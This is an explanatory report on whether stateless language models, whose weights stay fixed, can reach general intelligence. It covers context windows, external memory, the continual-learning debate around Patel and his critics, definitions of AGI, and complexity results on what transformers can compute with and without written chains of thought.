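# Does statelessness keep language models from general intelligence?

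## How a language model runs and what it keeps between calls

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its weights are numbers that its developer sets during training, and they stay fixed once the model is in use. Every output depends only on these weights and the text the model receives at that moment. Nothing carries over from earlier uses, so the model is called stateless. Chat products appear to remember a conversation because ordinary software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

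Researchers disagree about how much this matters. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

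Yet nine months earlier Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told a summit in India that current models fall short of general intelligence because they are largely "frozen" after training. According to Gaurav's (2026) account of the speech, they lack continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after release without the loss of earlier abilities. Hassabis had told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that the problem "has not been cracked yet". Others have built research programmes on the same diagnosis. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has founded a company with Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. A transcript attributed to Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab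 DeepSeek, also puts continual learning at the centre of DeepSeek's research, though EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) notes that the company has not officially confirmed it.

A model that starts every session from the same point helped settle a problem that had been open for more than 160 years, and prominent researchers regard that fixed starting point as a main obstacle to general intelligence. Whether these two facts conflict depends on what exactly the model lacks, which is easiest to see by looking at a single use.

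### One call, step by step

Developers use a model through an application programming interface, or API. Their program sends text to the model and receives text back. Each exchange is a call. In the simplest example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the program sends Claude a two-word greeting and gets "Hello!" in return.

Software first splits the text into tokens, each about a word or part of a word. The greeting and its formatting come to 12 tokens. The network converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists up through a stack of layers, several dozen or more in a large model. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw on information from earlier positions, and a further block of computation transforms the result. Information moves only up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones.

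At the top of the stack the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. In symbols, the run yields

P(next token | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ ; θ)

where x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far and θ stands for the weights. One such run from bottom to top is a forward pass. The software then picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. A later reply in Anthropic's example is 309 tokens long, so the network made about 309 passes to write it.

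θ is the same in all of those passes, and the text grows by one token each time. This gives the text a second function besides communication. A result that the network reaches in a deep layer is available to later tokens only in layers that are deeper still, as Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain. (The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models.) To bring that result back to the bottom of the stack, where the next pass begins, the model has to write it down as a token and read it again. Intermediate working of this kind is known as a chain of thought, and it matters a good deal because the number of layers limits how many dependent steps one pass can carry out.

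### Four places where state can sit

Information that affects a later output can sit in four places.

| Place | How long it lasts | How much it holds | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the developer trains a new version | Billions to trillions of numbers | The developer, through training |
| Key-value cache | Usually minutes to hours | Intermediate results for each token already read, in every layer | Only the forward pass |
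| Context window | One call, unless software sends the text again | Up to about a million tokens in many current models | The user, the developer's software, tools, and the model through its own output |
| External memory | As long as someone keeps the files | No fixed limit | People, software, and any model with the tools to do so |

The weights store what the model learned in training, including languages, facts, methods of proof and programming habits. Using the model does not change them. If a million people discuss a new law with a model, its weights contain no more about that law afterwards than before. The developer may collect these conversations and train the next version on them, but that is a separate process that usually ends in a new release.

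A model with a key-value cache is still stateless in the sense that matters here, because the same weights and the same text always produce the same cache, apart from rounding. For each token, every layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which attention uses when processing later tokens. These lists do not depend on later tokens, so the software can store them instead of recomputing them in every pass. In a model with 80 layers, whose keys and values have 1,024 numbers each at two bytes per number, the cache takes 2 × 1,024 × 80 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, for every token, and so about 33 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. Deleting it makes the next answer slower and more expensive to produce but does not change its content.

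The cache is also useless for any text that begins differently, because each stored list depends on everything before it. Anthropic therefore lets developers add new instructions at the end of a conversation, where they don't invalidate the stored results for the earlier part.

The context window is the text that the model can take into account at once. An experiment by Mozer and colleagues illustrates what is missing from it. They told Google's Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses only with "higher" or "lower" until the guess was right. The model answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. A person would have picked a number and remembered it. The model had not written a number down, so it had to make each new answer consistent with only the rules, guesses and earlier answers in the window.

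A version of Gemini 3 that does write out intermediate working chose 42 there, then answered "lower" when the guess was 42. This is a different failure, because the number was in the model's input and the model did not use it. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained other models to avoid this error. The two games are better taken as illustrations than as measurements of what current models can do.

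External memory is anything stored outside the model that software can put into the context window, such as files, databases and notes from earlier sessions. It has no fixed size limit, but only what enters the window can affect the model's output. A person or program must therefore choose what to retrieve, and can choose badly even if the notes are perfect.

### The model and the system around it

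Anthropic tells developers that its Messages API "is stateless" and that they must always send the full conversational history. In its example, the second request contains the greeting, the reply and a new question, and the input grows from 12 tokens to 30. If each turn of a conversation adds 500 tokens, the hundredth request contains 50,000 tokens, and the hundred requests together contain about 2.5 million. The key-value cache exists largely to avoid reprocessing all the repeated tokens.

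Developers also don't have to send a true history. Anthropic says that they can insert synthetic replies that Claude never wrote. The model has no record of its own to compare these with, whereas a person handed a forged transcript of yesterday's conversation could object that it went differently.

Anthropic is also testing a feature that keeps the conversation on its servers, so that each request sends only what is new. The stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. This changes where the history is stored between calls but does not change the weights. For long conversations, Google's *Manage application history* warns that an application cannot send the entire history with every request and has to select the relevant part.

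A scaffold is software that calls a language model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a search engine or a code editor, and stores the outputs. An agent is a model that runs in a scaffold and acts over many steps. Anthropic sells a ready-made scaffold alongside the bare interface to its models, and recommends the scaffold for long-running tasks.

The difference between model and system can be put exactly. Write mₜ for the contents of the external memory after step t, and uₜ for the new input at that step. Then

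yₜ = f(select(mₜ₋₁, uₜ) ; θ)

mₜ = write(mₜ₋₁, yₜ)

Here "select" is whatever assembles the text for the call, f is the model with its token loop, yₜ is the output, and "write" is whatever saves some of that output. The function f and the weights θ never change, but the memory m does. Each value of m depends on the previous one, which is what it means to have state. A stateless model can therefore be the main component of a system with state. Someone who says that language models remember nothing and someone who says that a coding agent remembered last week's bug may both be right, because the first is describing the model and the second is describing the whole system.

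The system's state may not do the same job as a person's. Stephen Downes, a writer on learning and technology, argues in *What is agent memory?* (2026) that the resemblance is superficial. On his view, the weights in people are never frozen and "the model is the memory". The brain has no separate store to read from and write to, so people keep such stores outside it, as sticky notes, textbooks and alarm clocks. These add to a brain that changes with use, whereas an agent has notes but its model's weights stay fixed. The two sides disagree mostly about whether good enough notes can make up the difference.

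### The comparison with amnesia

The usual comparison for a language model is a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. In *Memento and Large Language Models* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared models to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who relies on notes, photographs and tattoos addressed to himself. Barak showed how notes help a model by asking ChatGPT for a poem about the 2022 football World Cup final, which was played after its training had ended. The poem was vague and named neither team. With a summary of the Wikipedia article on the match in its context window, ChatGPT wrote about Argentina, France, Kylian Mbappé's three goals and the penalty shootout.

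Barak also pointed to an advantage that language models have over Shelby, which he called time travel. The software can start over from before a wrong answer, while Shelby can't undo what he did because of a bad note. When Barak asked ChatGPT to prove the false claim that there are finitely many prime numbers, it went along with the request. He then had it list the questions its answer took a position on, looked these up with a search engine, and asked again with summaries of the results in the window. This time the model replied that there are infinitely many primes and that no such proof is possible.

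The comparison with amnesia is misleading in other respects. A model loses nothing from its weights between sessions, whereas "amnesia" suggests a loss. The model keeps far broader knowledge than any person has but can't add to it, because developers switch off training, which can put new text into the weights, at release. Within a session, a model can also keep track of much more than a patient with amnesia can. Barak's ChatGPT had room for 2,048 tokens of input and output combined, and windows have since grown several hundredfold, to the length of several books.

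Henry Molaison, the patient whose case Barak mentions, kept a kind of learning that a released model lacks. He could still improve at a motor skill over several days of practice, without remembering the practice. A released model's weights do not change with practice, and anything it gains from a session comes through text. Molaison's case also complicates Downes's picture of a brain with no separate memory system, because his injury removed most of his ability to form new memories but left the old ones largely in place.

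### What the dispute is about

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means the ability to do, and to learn to do, about the full range of intellectual work that people can. Some definitions count only performance. Benjamin Larsen, in an interview for the World Economic Forum, also includes learning, describing a system that can "understand and learn and apply knowledge" across tasks comparable to a human being's. The essay *Continual Learning* describes AGI as performing as well as the average human across all cognitive abilities. It reports that when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measured models against a list of such abilities, the models scored effectively zero on long-term memory storage. A definition that required lasting storage inside the model would by itself answer the question of whether statelessness prevents AGI, but the definition used here leaves it open because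 a system might learn to do new work some other way.

Three questions run together in the dispute, about computation, learning and cost.

Barak argues that a finite context does not fundamentally limit which calculations a fixed network can carry out, however long they are, if it can write and reread text. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, also has a fixed set of rules and looks at one cell of its memory at a time, and it can compute anything that any computer can. Mistakes along the way make this harder, but theorists have tools, such as error-correcting codes, for computing reliably with unreliable parts. The argument assumes that the network follows its rules well enough for such tools to work, which has to be tested by experiment.

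A proof about Turing machines does not answer Hassabis's complaint that models do not learn from experience once deployed. Fixed rules do not prevent learning in principle, since an ordinary computer runs new programs without new circuits. It is unclear, however, whether a trained network can read notes on an unfamiliar concept or skill and then work with it as well as with those it learned in training. If it can, notes might replace changes to the weights, but if notes only let it recombine what it learned in training, adding more notes will not help.

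Even if both answers are favourable, an agent that needs 200,000 tokens of notes to do a job must process them, or keep their cache, every time it does that job, whereas a person who has learned the job can simply start. Mozer and colleagues accept that writing out intermediate steps gets around a transformer's depth limit, but object that it uses computation and memory inefficiently. Almost any amount of computation and memory may be acceptable for a theorem that someone needs to prove once, but the amount required could decide whether anyone uses an office assistant that has to recall the same thousand small preferences every working day.

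## The argument that general intelligence needs lasting memory

The case against stateless models has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Doing the full range of intellectual work requires getting better at a job while doing it.
2. Getting better in this way requires a lasting change inside the learner.
3. A language model undergoes no such change once it is in use.
4. A language model in use therefore cannot do the full range of intellectual work, so it is not generally intelligent.

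If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. People who make the argument mostly defend the claim about work, since nobody disputes that today's models run on fixed weights. Critics mostly answer that a system can improve even if the model itself doesn't change.

### Coaching a person and coaching a model

Dwarkesh Patel made the argument widely known with an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), on which he interviews AI researchers. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools with language models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick clips to post online and help him write essays one passage at a time. He rated the results five out of ten, even though the tasks were short and consisted only of text, which should suit a language model. His main complaint was that the results did not improve with time. His human editors had become very good by noticing small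 things and thinking about what his audience liked, but with a model, all he could do was rewrite the instructions.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of children. As soon as a child makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next child, who has to play from those alone. He argued that no instructions would be good enough. The analogy overstates the problem in one respect, because each child starts as a beginner, whereas each session with a model starts with everything the model learned in training. A series of professional musicians who each get notes on the band would be a closer match. The notes would help them a good deal, though probably less than a year of playing with the band would.

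Patel found that models did improve within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but once he had replaced a paragraph with his own version, it made good suggestions for the next. The model could pick up his taste from an example, but the improvement ended with the session. He doubted that a written summary could preserve it for the next one. Even in programming, where most of what matters is already text, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code would often undo an optimisation it had worked out with him, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it.

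Six months later, Patel (2025) based a similar argument on what developers were doing, rather than on users' experience, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training would be pointless if models would soon be able to learn on the job, as people do without rehearsing every program they might ever need. If models would not soon be able to do this, he argued, general intelligence was not close.

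The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company that expected its models to be able to learn on the job three years from now would still want to sell one that can use Excel this year. People also spend many years in school and training before they are useful at work.

His best example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a standard problem and that a model would be easy to train for it. Patel thought this missed why the biologist is valuable, which is that nobody has to build one training process for the way her laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task specific to her laboratory. He accepted that it is efficient to train common skills, such as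 using a browser, into a model once for everyone. But he thought that most jobs also require many skills specific to one company, and that these differ from day to day even for the same person.

Patel also considered the reply that AI companies need only build an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn. He thought it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. His objection is harder to defend now that Alpöge, working with Claude, has found the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since Claude's weights were fixed too. But a computer can check a proof line by line, and it is much harder to tell whether a new learning method will work in an office over several months.

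### Amnesia and accumulating errors

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Seth Herd compared a language model to a person with amnesia and asked how employable that person would be. Someone with broad knowledge and dense anterograde amnesia could do simple office tasks by following instructions. But even data entry goes better when the worker learns to recognise common errors and odd cases. A supervisor needs to tell an ordinary worker only once that two fields tend to get swapped, but has to add this to the written instructions for a worker with amnesia, and the instructions grow longer with every such case.

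Herd gave two further reasons why memory matters. Without it, a model that has worked out something important for its task must repeat the same reasoning next time, and may not reach the answer again. Large projects also contain parts that depend on one another, so whoever does them has to remember which parts are finished. Yet Herd's conclusion was nearly the opposite of Patel's. Herd expected language-model agents to get useful memory soon, from better management of the context window, retrieval of stored records and further training, and thought none of these needed a breakthrough. In Herd's view, general incompetence was the main obstacle for agents in 2025.

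The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a broader claim, that frozen weights explain many of the odd weaknesses of language models. A commenter on *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* summarised the claim as saying that models learn nothing new after release, while all but the simplest tasks require learning throughout. Gwern pointed to measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which success rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. People do not fail in this pattern, because someone who has not solved a problem in four hours may well solve it in forty-eight, and may learn to do reliably a step they first got wrong.

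A calculation shows how learning could produce this difference. Suppose that a task succeeds only if every step is right, and that a worker who does not learn gets 1% of steps wrong. That worker's chance of completing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500. A second worker starts with the same error rate but halves it every 100 steps. This worker has a 14% chance of completing 500 steps, and at least a 13% chance of completing a task of any length.

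Better training can also help a model complete longer tasks. By the same calculation, a model that never learns on the job but gets only 0.1% of steps wrong completes 500 steps 61% of the time, far more often than the worker who learns. At 5,000 steps its chance falls to 0.7%, and the worker who learns is ahead again. Participants in the forum debate argued against Gwern that each new generation of models had moved the whole curve towards longer tasks. One also objected that Gwern was describing better learning from few examples, which has little to do with whether the learning is continual. A steep curve also does not show that the weights are the cause, since a model that reads about its earlier mistakes in its context window can also make fewer of them.

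### Which work depends on learning on the job

The first premise requires only that some of the work people do depends on improvement, since a system that cannot improve would then fall short of the full range. Patel, for example, estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, models would have replaced less than a quarter of white-collar employment, because they could do many separate tasks but could not build up the context that a job needs.

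Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that learning on the job is very useful, but thought that something else usually held models back. Models could not yet match a person given three hours for a software engineering task, which Greenblatt attributed to confusion and poor work as agents. A year later, Wiblin (2026) reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that models were completing software tasks that take a professional a full day. These newer models did not learn on the job either, so a lack of lasting memory cannot have stopped the earlier ones at three hours.

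This evidence covers only part of the premise. Herd suspected that the tasks in METR's measurements had been selected, in effect, for not needing much memory. A task that a newcomer can finish from a written description is useful for testing because it is self-contained, but for the same reason it cannot show how a system would compare with someone who has been in the job for six months.

The technology writer Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, objected to treating Patel's experience as evidence. He argued that a hundred hours is very little practice, because most people he knew in the field put in that much every week or two. He also argued that memory features and saved context files already preserve a user's preferences between sessions, so Patel's complaint about losing them sounded to him like that of someone who closes the browser and starts over.

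Miessler is right that preferences can survive the end of a session, but this answers only part of Patel's complaint. A file can record that Patel likes short clips, but it is less clear whether it can hold what an editor learns from six months of watching which clips do well. Miessler gives no example of a system whose work improved over months in this way, and he accepts that AI could not yet fully replace a high-end video editor.

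### Where the change has to happen

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagrees that the change must happen inside the learner. In the newsletter Interconnects, he called continual learning, as Patel describes it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". In his view, AI developers do not need to copy the way people learn, just as engineers did not need to copy birds to build airliners. A system that keeps a full record of someone's work and retrieves the right parts for a capable model would eventually seem to learn continually.

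Lambert's reply was a forecast about systems that did not yet exist, and he admitted that he knew of nobody who had thoroughly put the context of their job into a form that a model could read. Everything published on Interconnects came to only 500,000 tokens by one model's estimate, which would fit in some existing context windows, but he had never tried putting it in one.

Some later testimony supports him. Reece (2026), a software developer, wrote that the memory of the AI tools he used was "almost indistinguishable from learning". One of his tools had built up 7 megabytes of small text files. At about four characters per token, that is about 1.75 million tokens, more than many current models can read at once. Reece reported an impression and did not measure whether the tool's work had improved.

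Some definitions of learning require a change in the model's weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from early 2026, describes learning as, at its core, what happens when a model updates its weights. This definition makes the second premise true, but it does not help the argument. The claim about work was that a worker has to get better at the job. Unless someone shows that getting better requires a change in the weights, the argument uses "learning" in two different senses.

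Three arguments might supply the step. Patel's saxophone example suggests that some skills cannot be put into words at all. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues something similar about new concepts. Gwern asked why anyone would still train a model on a set of documents, instead of putting them into its context window, if reading were as good as training.

Gwern's question shows that reading cannot replace training on trillions of tokens. It is weaker evidence that reading cannot supply the knowledge needed for one job, which is far smaller and builds on what the model already knows. Patel's example applies best to physical skills, which fall outside the intellectual work at issue here. Telling the macrophages apart is a better test because it is intellectual work that is hard to describe in words. A model that accepts images could look at a few dozen labelled slides in its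 context window, and experiments can test whether that works as well as training.

The argument assumes that a deployed model undergoes no lasting change. This is true of current practice, but it could become less true without any new kind of model. In a reply to Patel, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, described developers adding a training run every week, and eventually every day, using data that includes real work. The model's weights would still be fixed during each session, but with daily training it would learn from Monday's mistakes by Tuesday, and the argument would lose most of its force.

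### Impossible, too expensive or slower

"Cannot" in the conclusion could mean that a system with fixed weights is unable to do the work, that it would need too many resources to do it, or that it would take longer to learn how.

The claim of impossibility is the hardest to defend, given Barak's point about Turing machines. Patel makes a weaker claim, that current models do not yet learn as humans do, and he expects AI that does within a decade or two.

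Much of Patel's case is about effort. A company could train a classifier for one laboratory's slides, but he objects that doing this for every small task is not worth the work. Greenblatt thought that simple further training would probably solve Patel's transcript and clip problems, and that a model could run the training itself, although nobody had yet made this into an easy product. If agents can collect the examples, train the classifier and check it without help, building one for a single laboratory may take little enough human effort to be worthwhile.

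Greenblatt also thought that people and models differed only in degree. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning does roughly the same. Models judged their own work less reliably and learned less from each attempt. Greenblatt wrote that both abilities were improving, and that developers could partly make up for slow learning by training a model once on far more experience than any person has and then using it everywhere. That works for skills that many workplaces share, but not for the slides of a laboratory that produces only a few hundred a year.

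Prominent people in the industry disagree about how serious the gap is. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, saw some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that language models would be transformational even if they never learned continually. He and Patel could both be right, because a technology can transform an economy even if it can't do every job in it.

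### Definitions that decide the question

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, argued in September 2026 that "AGI is AI that learns continuously." Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Thompson disagreed because Astra's weights do not change with use. He had recently planned a home server with Claude, whose training data ended in January, and found that it could not grasp how much memory chip prices had risen by August. A web search could supply the current price, but Claude kept urging him to wait for prices to fall, so its advice still rested on an outdated picture of the market.

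Thompson considered whether a model with notes might qualify. Claude Code, launched in early 2025, wrote many notes to files and reread them when it returned to a task, which he called a crude form of memory. He decided that this isn't continuous learning but added that it may not matter, since writing things down is also how human knowledge accumulated. By his definition, then, a system could do all the work people do and still not be AGI.

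*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, and both got zero for long-term memory storage.

The memory tests cover associations (4 points), the gist of stories and events (3) and exact recall (3). In one, the examiner teaches the AI an invented cipher and asks it to use the cipher after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In others it must recall a phone number or the plot of a 3,000-word story, or keep using the Oxford comma a week after the user asked for it. Each test runs in a new session with external tools disabled.

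Under these rules, a stateless model can score only by luck. Its answer in the second session is f(q ; θ), where q is the question and θ the weights. The material from the first session is not an input, so the answer would be the same whatever the examiner had taught. The zero therefore follows from how the model runs, and testing a more capable model of the same kind would not change it. The forum post *A Bad Definition of AGI* makes this objection. It calls GPT-5's zero unsurprising and questions whether every generally intelligent system would have to pass such a test.

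Disabling the tools is reasonable for measuring memory, since someone who reads a phone number from a card has not remembered it. But an employer would not usually mind if they used the card. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that long context windows and retrieval are "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness. They argue that long contexts are inefficient and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. This claim about performance could turn out to be false, and it bears more directly on the dispute than the score does.

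The total depends on how one combines the ten scores. With simple addition, perfect memory would have raised GPT-5 only from 57 to 67, and a model with no memory that was perfect at everything else would reach 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a model would still be severely limited by a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes scoring that reflects this concern, on the ground that an extreme deficit in one ability usually impairs a person as a whole. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for memory would reduce its total to zero.

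Khoja, who had worked on the definition, and Hiscott drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same scores in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They thought ordinary engineering could probably close every gap except memory. They expected memory to require a breakthrough, perhaps lasting updates to the weights, but one no larger than the step to the first reasoning models in 2024.

Other definitions of AGI leave open whether lasting memory is necessary, or imply that it isn't. Patel counts a system as AGI if it can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, by whatever means. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Robin Sloan, who says AGI is already here because language models, unlike earlier AI systems, are not limited to one purpose.

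| Source | What AGI requires | A model with fixed weights and excellent notes |
|---|---|---|
| Stratechery | Continuous learning | Does not count, whatever it can do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | An educated adult's level in ten abilities, with memory tested without tools | Does not count, and scores at most 90 of 100 |
| Patel | Complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs | Counts if it can do the jobs |
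| Sloan, quoted by Willison | Generality, as opposed to a single purpose | Already counts |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of such definitions, notes that the one based on human abilities leaves unstated whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. The answer also matters for a model with notes, which depends on someone or something to give it the right text.

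### The version that survives

The original argument fails as a proof, because it assumes that improvement has to happen inside the model. A more modest version avoids that assumption:

1. Many jobs depend on skills and knowledge that belong to one workplace, keep changing and are mostly unwritten, so no developer can train them into a model beforehand.
2. A system whose weights stay fixed can use what it learns in such a job only by storing it outside the model and putting it back into the context window.
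3. Some of what a person would learn in the job does not survive this process, or costs too much to store and read again each time.
4. In these jobs the system therefore falls further behind a person the longer both of them work.

The claim about jobs is plausible for most offices and laboratories. Sutton and Javed hold a more general version, which Sequoia Capital summarises as the view that the world is too complex for any agent to stop updating what it knows. The claim about storage follows from how a stateless model runs. The argument therefore depends mostly on how much is lost and what it takes to keep the rest. So far each side has offered mostly anecdotes: Claude Code undoing Patel's optimisation, and Reece's 7 megabytes of useful notes.

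For the system to keep up, someone or something has to notice what is worth keeping, record it in a usable form and find it again when it is needed. The model then has to act on it about as well as on what it learned in training. A failure at any of these steps could be enough to hold the system back, but it would be hard to see on the first day, when the person knows no more about the job than the system does. Wiblin counts the difference between clean tasks and messy real work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI, and describes attempts to study it by letting AI managers run a real café and a real shop. Experiments like these can follow a system for months as it deals with the same staff and suppliers, and can show whether it keeps repeating its mistakes.

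## What a fixed network can compute with and without written working

Whether a model with notes can learn a job depends partly on whether a network with fixed weights can carry out the calculations the job requires. Barak thought it could, provided that it can write and reread text. Theorists have shown that, if a widely held conjecture is true, a network that has to answer at once will fail on some simple puzzles at some lengths. The same network can solve them at every length if it writes down one line per step.

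### A fixed number of rounds

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a network can carry out in one forward pass, and it does not grow with the input. An 80-layer network runs the same 80 layers in sequence whether a question has ten words or 100,000. It does more work on the longer question, but all the extra work happens in parallel.

This causes trouble when a situation keeps changing. Suppose that its state after sentence t is

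sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the new sentence and f is the rule for updating. As Mozer and colleagues explain, the network can compute sₜ only after sₜ₋₁, and so only in a higher layer. If it updates the state one sentence at a time, the state moves up the stack until no layers are left.

Two steps can be enough to cause a mistake. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Asked what Fred should wear on his feet, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank. Asked next whether he would find a cash machine at this bank, it answered that this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues explain that the meaning "river bank" emerges only in a network's upper layers, so the lower layers lack it when they process the next question. Measurements inside a smaller model support this explanation. Newer models make the mistake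 much less often.

Complexity theorists use circuits to study computation in a fixed number of rounds. A circuit consists of gates, each of which takes in some zeros and ones and outputs a single zero or one. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its one input. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve in a fixed number of rounds, meaning that the longest path through the circuit stays the same length however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers are both in TC0.

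Transformers without written working can solve only problems in TC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the proof, which replaces each layer with a small circuit. Attention averages over all positions in the text, which requires majority gates, and the rest of the layer is simpler. Since the number of layers is fixed, the stacked circuits also have a fixed depth, as TC0 requires. The proof lets the numbers inside the network become slightly more precise as the input gets longer, so that the network can at least count its positions. A network whose precision is fixed is even weaker.

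### Five cups

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and finally 1 and 5. What is the order at the end?

Problems like this, which involve working out the result of a series of changes described in a text, are called state tracking. Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, but the problem is hard because the order of the swaps matters. Swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 turns ABCDE into CBEDA, but the same two swaps in reverse turn it into EBADC. Tracking a light switch is much easier because whether the light is on at the end depends only on how many times someone pressed the switch. A circuit with majority gates can count the presses in a few rounds.

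One can still solve the cups puzzle faster than one swap at a time by combining neighboring swaps in pairs. Each pair amounts to a single rearrangement, and the next round combines those rearrangements in the same way. Each round halves the number that remain, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The puzzle is therefore in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, so that doubling the input adds only a fixed amount of depth.

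NC1 contains everything in TC0. Most theorists believe it also contains more, but nobody has proved it. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that every problem in NC1 can be translated into a problem of rearranging five objects. A circuit of fixed depth that solved the cups puzzle at every length could therefore solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. So unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the puzzle at every length without written working. Five is the smallest number of cups for which this holds. With four, the order of the swaps still matters, but the puzzle breaks into a few stages of counting and lies in TC0.

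The puzzle also appears in ordinary tasks. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, found it in computer programs that repeatedly swap the values of variables and in stories whose characters trade coins. They also proved that following a chess game is equally hard if the record gives only each move's starting and ending squares.

These results concern puzzles of unlimited length. Combining a million swaps in pairs takes 20 rounds, and an 80-layer network would have four layers for each round, so the theorem does not show that it must fail on any text that fits in its window. But the network would have to learn to combine swaps in pairs, which seems difficult. Merrill and colleagues trained small networks on a closely related puzzle and recorded how many layers they needed to reach 90% accuracy. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state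 after every token, needed one layer at every length, while transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew. The same was true of transformers on an easier puzzle that lies in TC0, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from training and would remain even if TC0 and NC1 were equal.

### What written working adds

A model that can write may put down the order of the cups after every swap.

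| Positions swapped | Order the model writes |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 1 and 2 | D C E B A |
| 3 and 4 | D C B E A |
| 1 and 5 | A C B E D |

To write a new line, the model needs only the previous line and the next swap. With 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, a table of 1,200 entries covers every case, which is easily small enough to fit in a network's weights. The millionth line requires no more depth than the first, because the model's first layer reads the current order as text each time.

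Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how the gain depends on the amount of writing. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of steps that the model may write before it answers. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their main result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, CoT(t) is the set that some transformer can solve with t written steps, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The left half means that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one step for each step of the machine. The right half limits what a transformer can solve this way, because a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in at most about the square of the number of steps.

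| Written steps | What transformers can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Four cups |
| About log n | Little or nothing more | None known |
| About n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do | Five cups |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Finding out whether a network of one-way streets connects two places |
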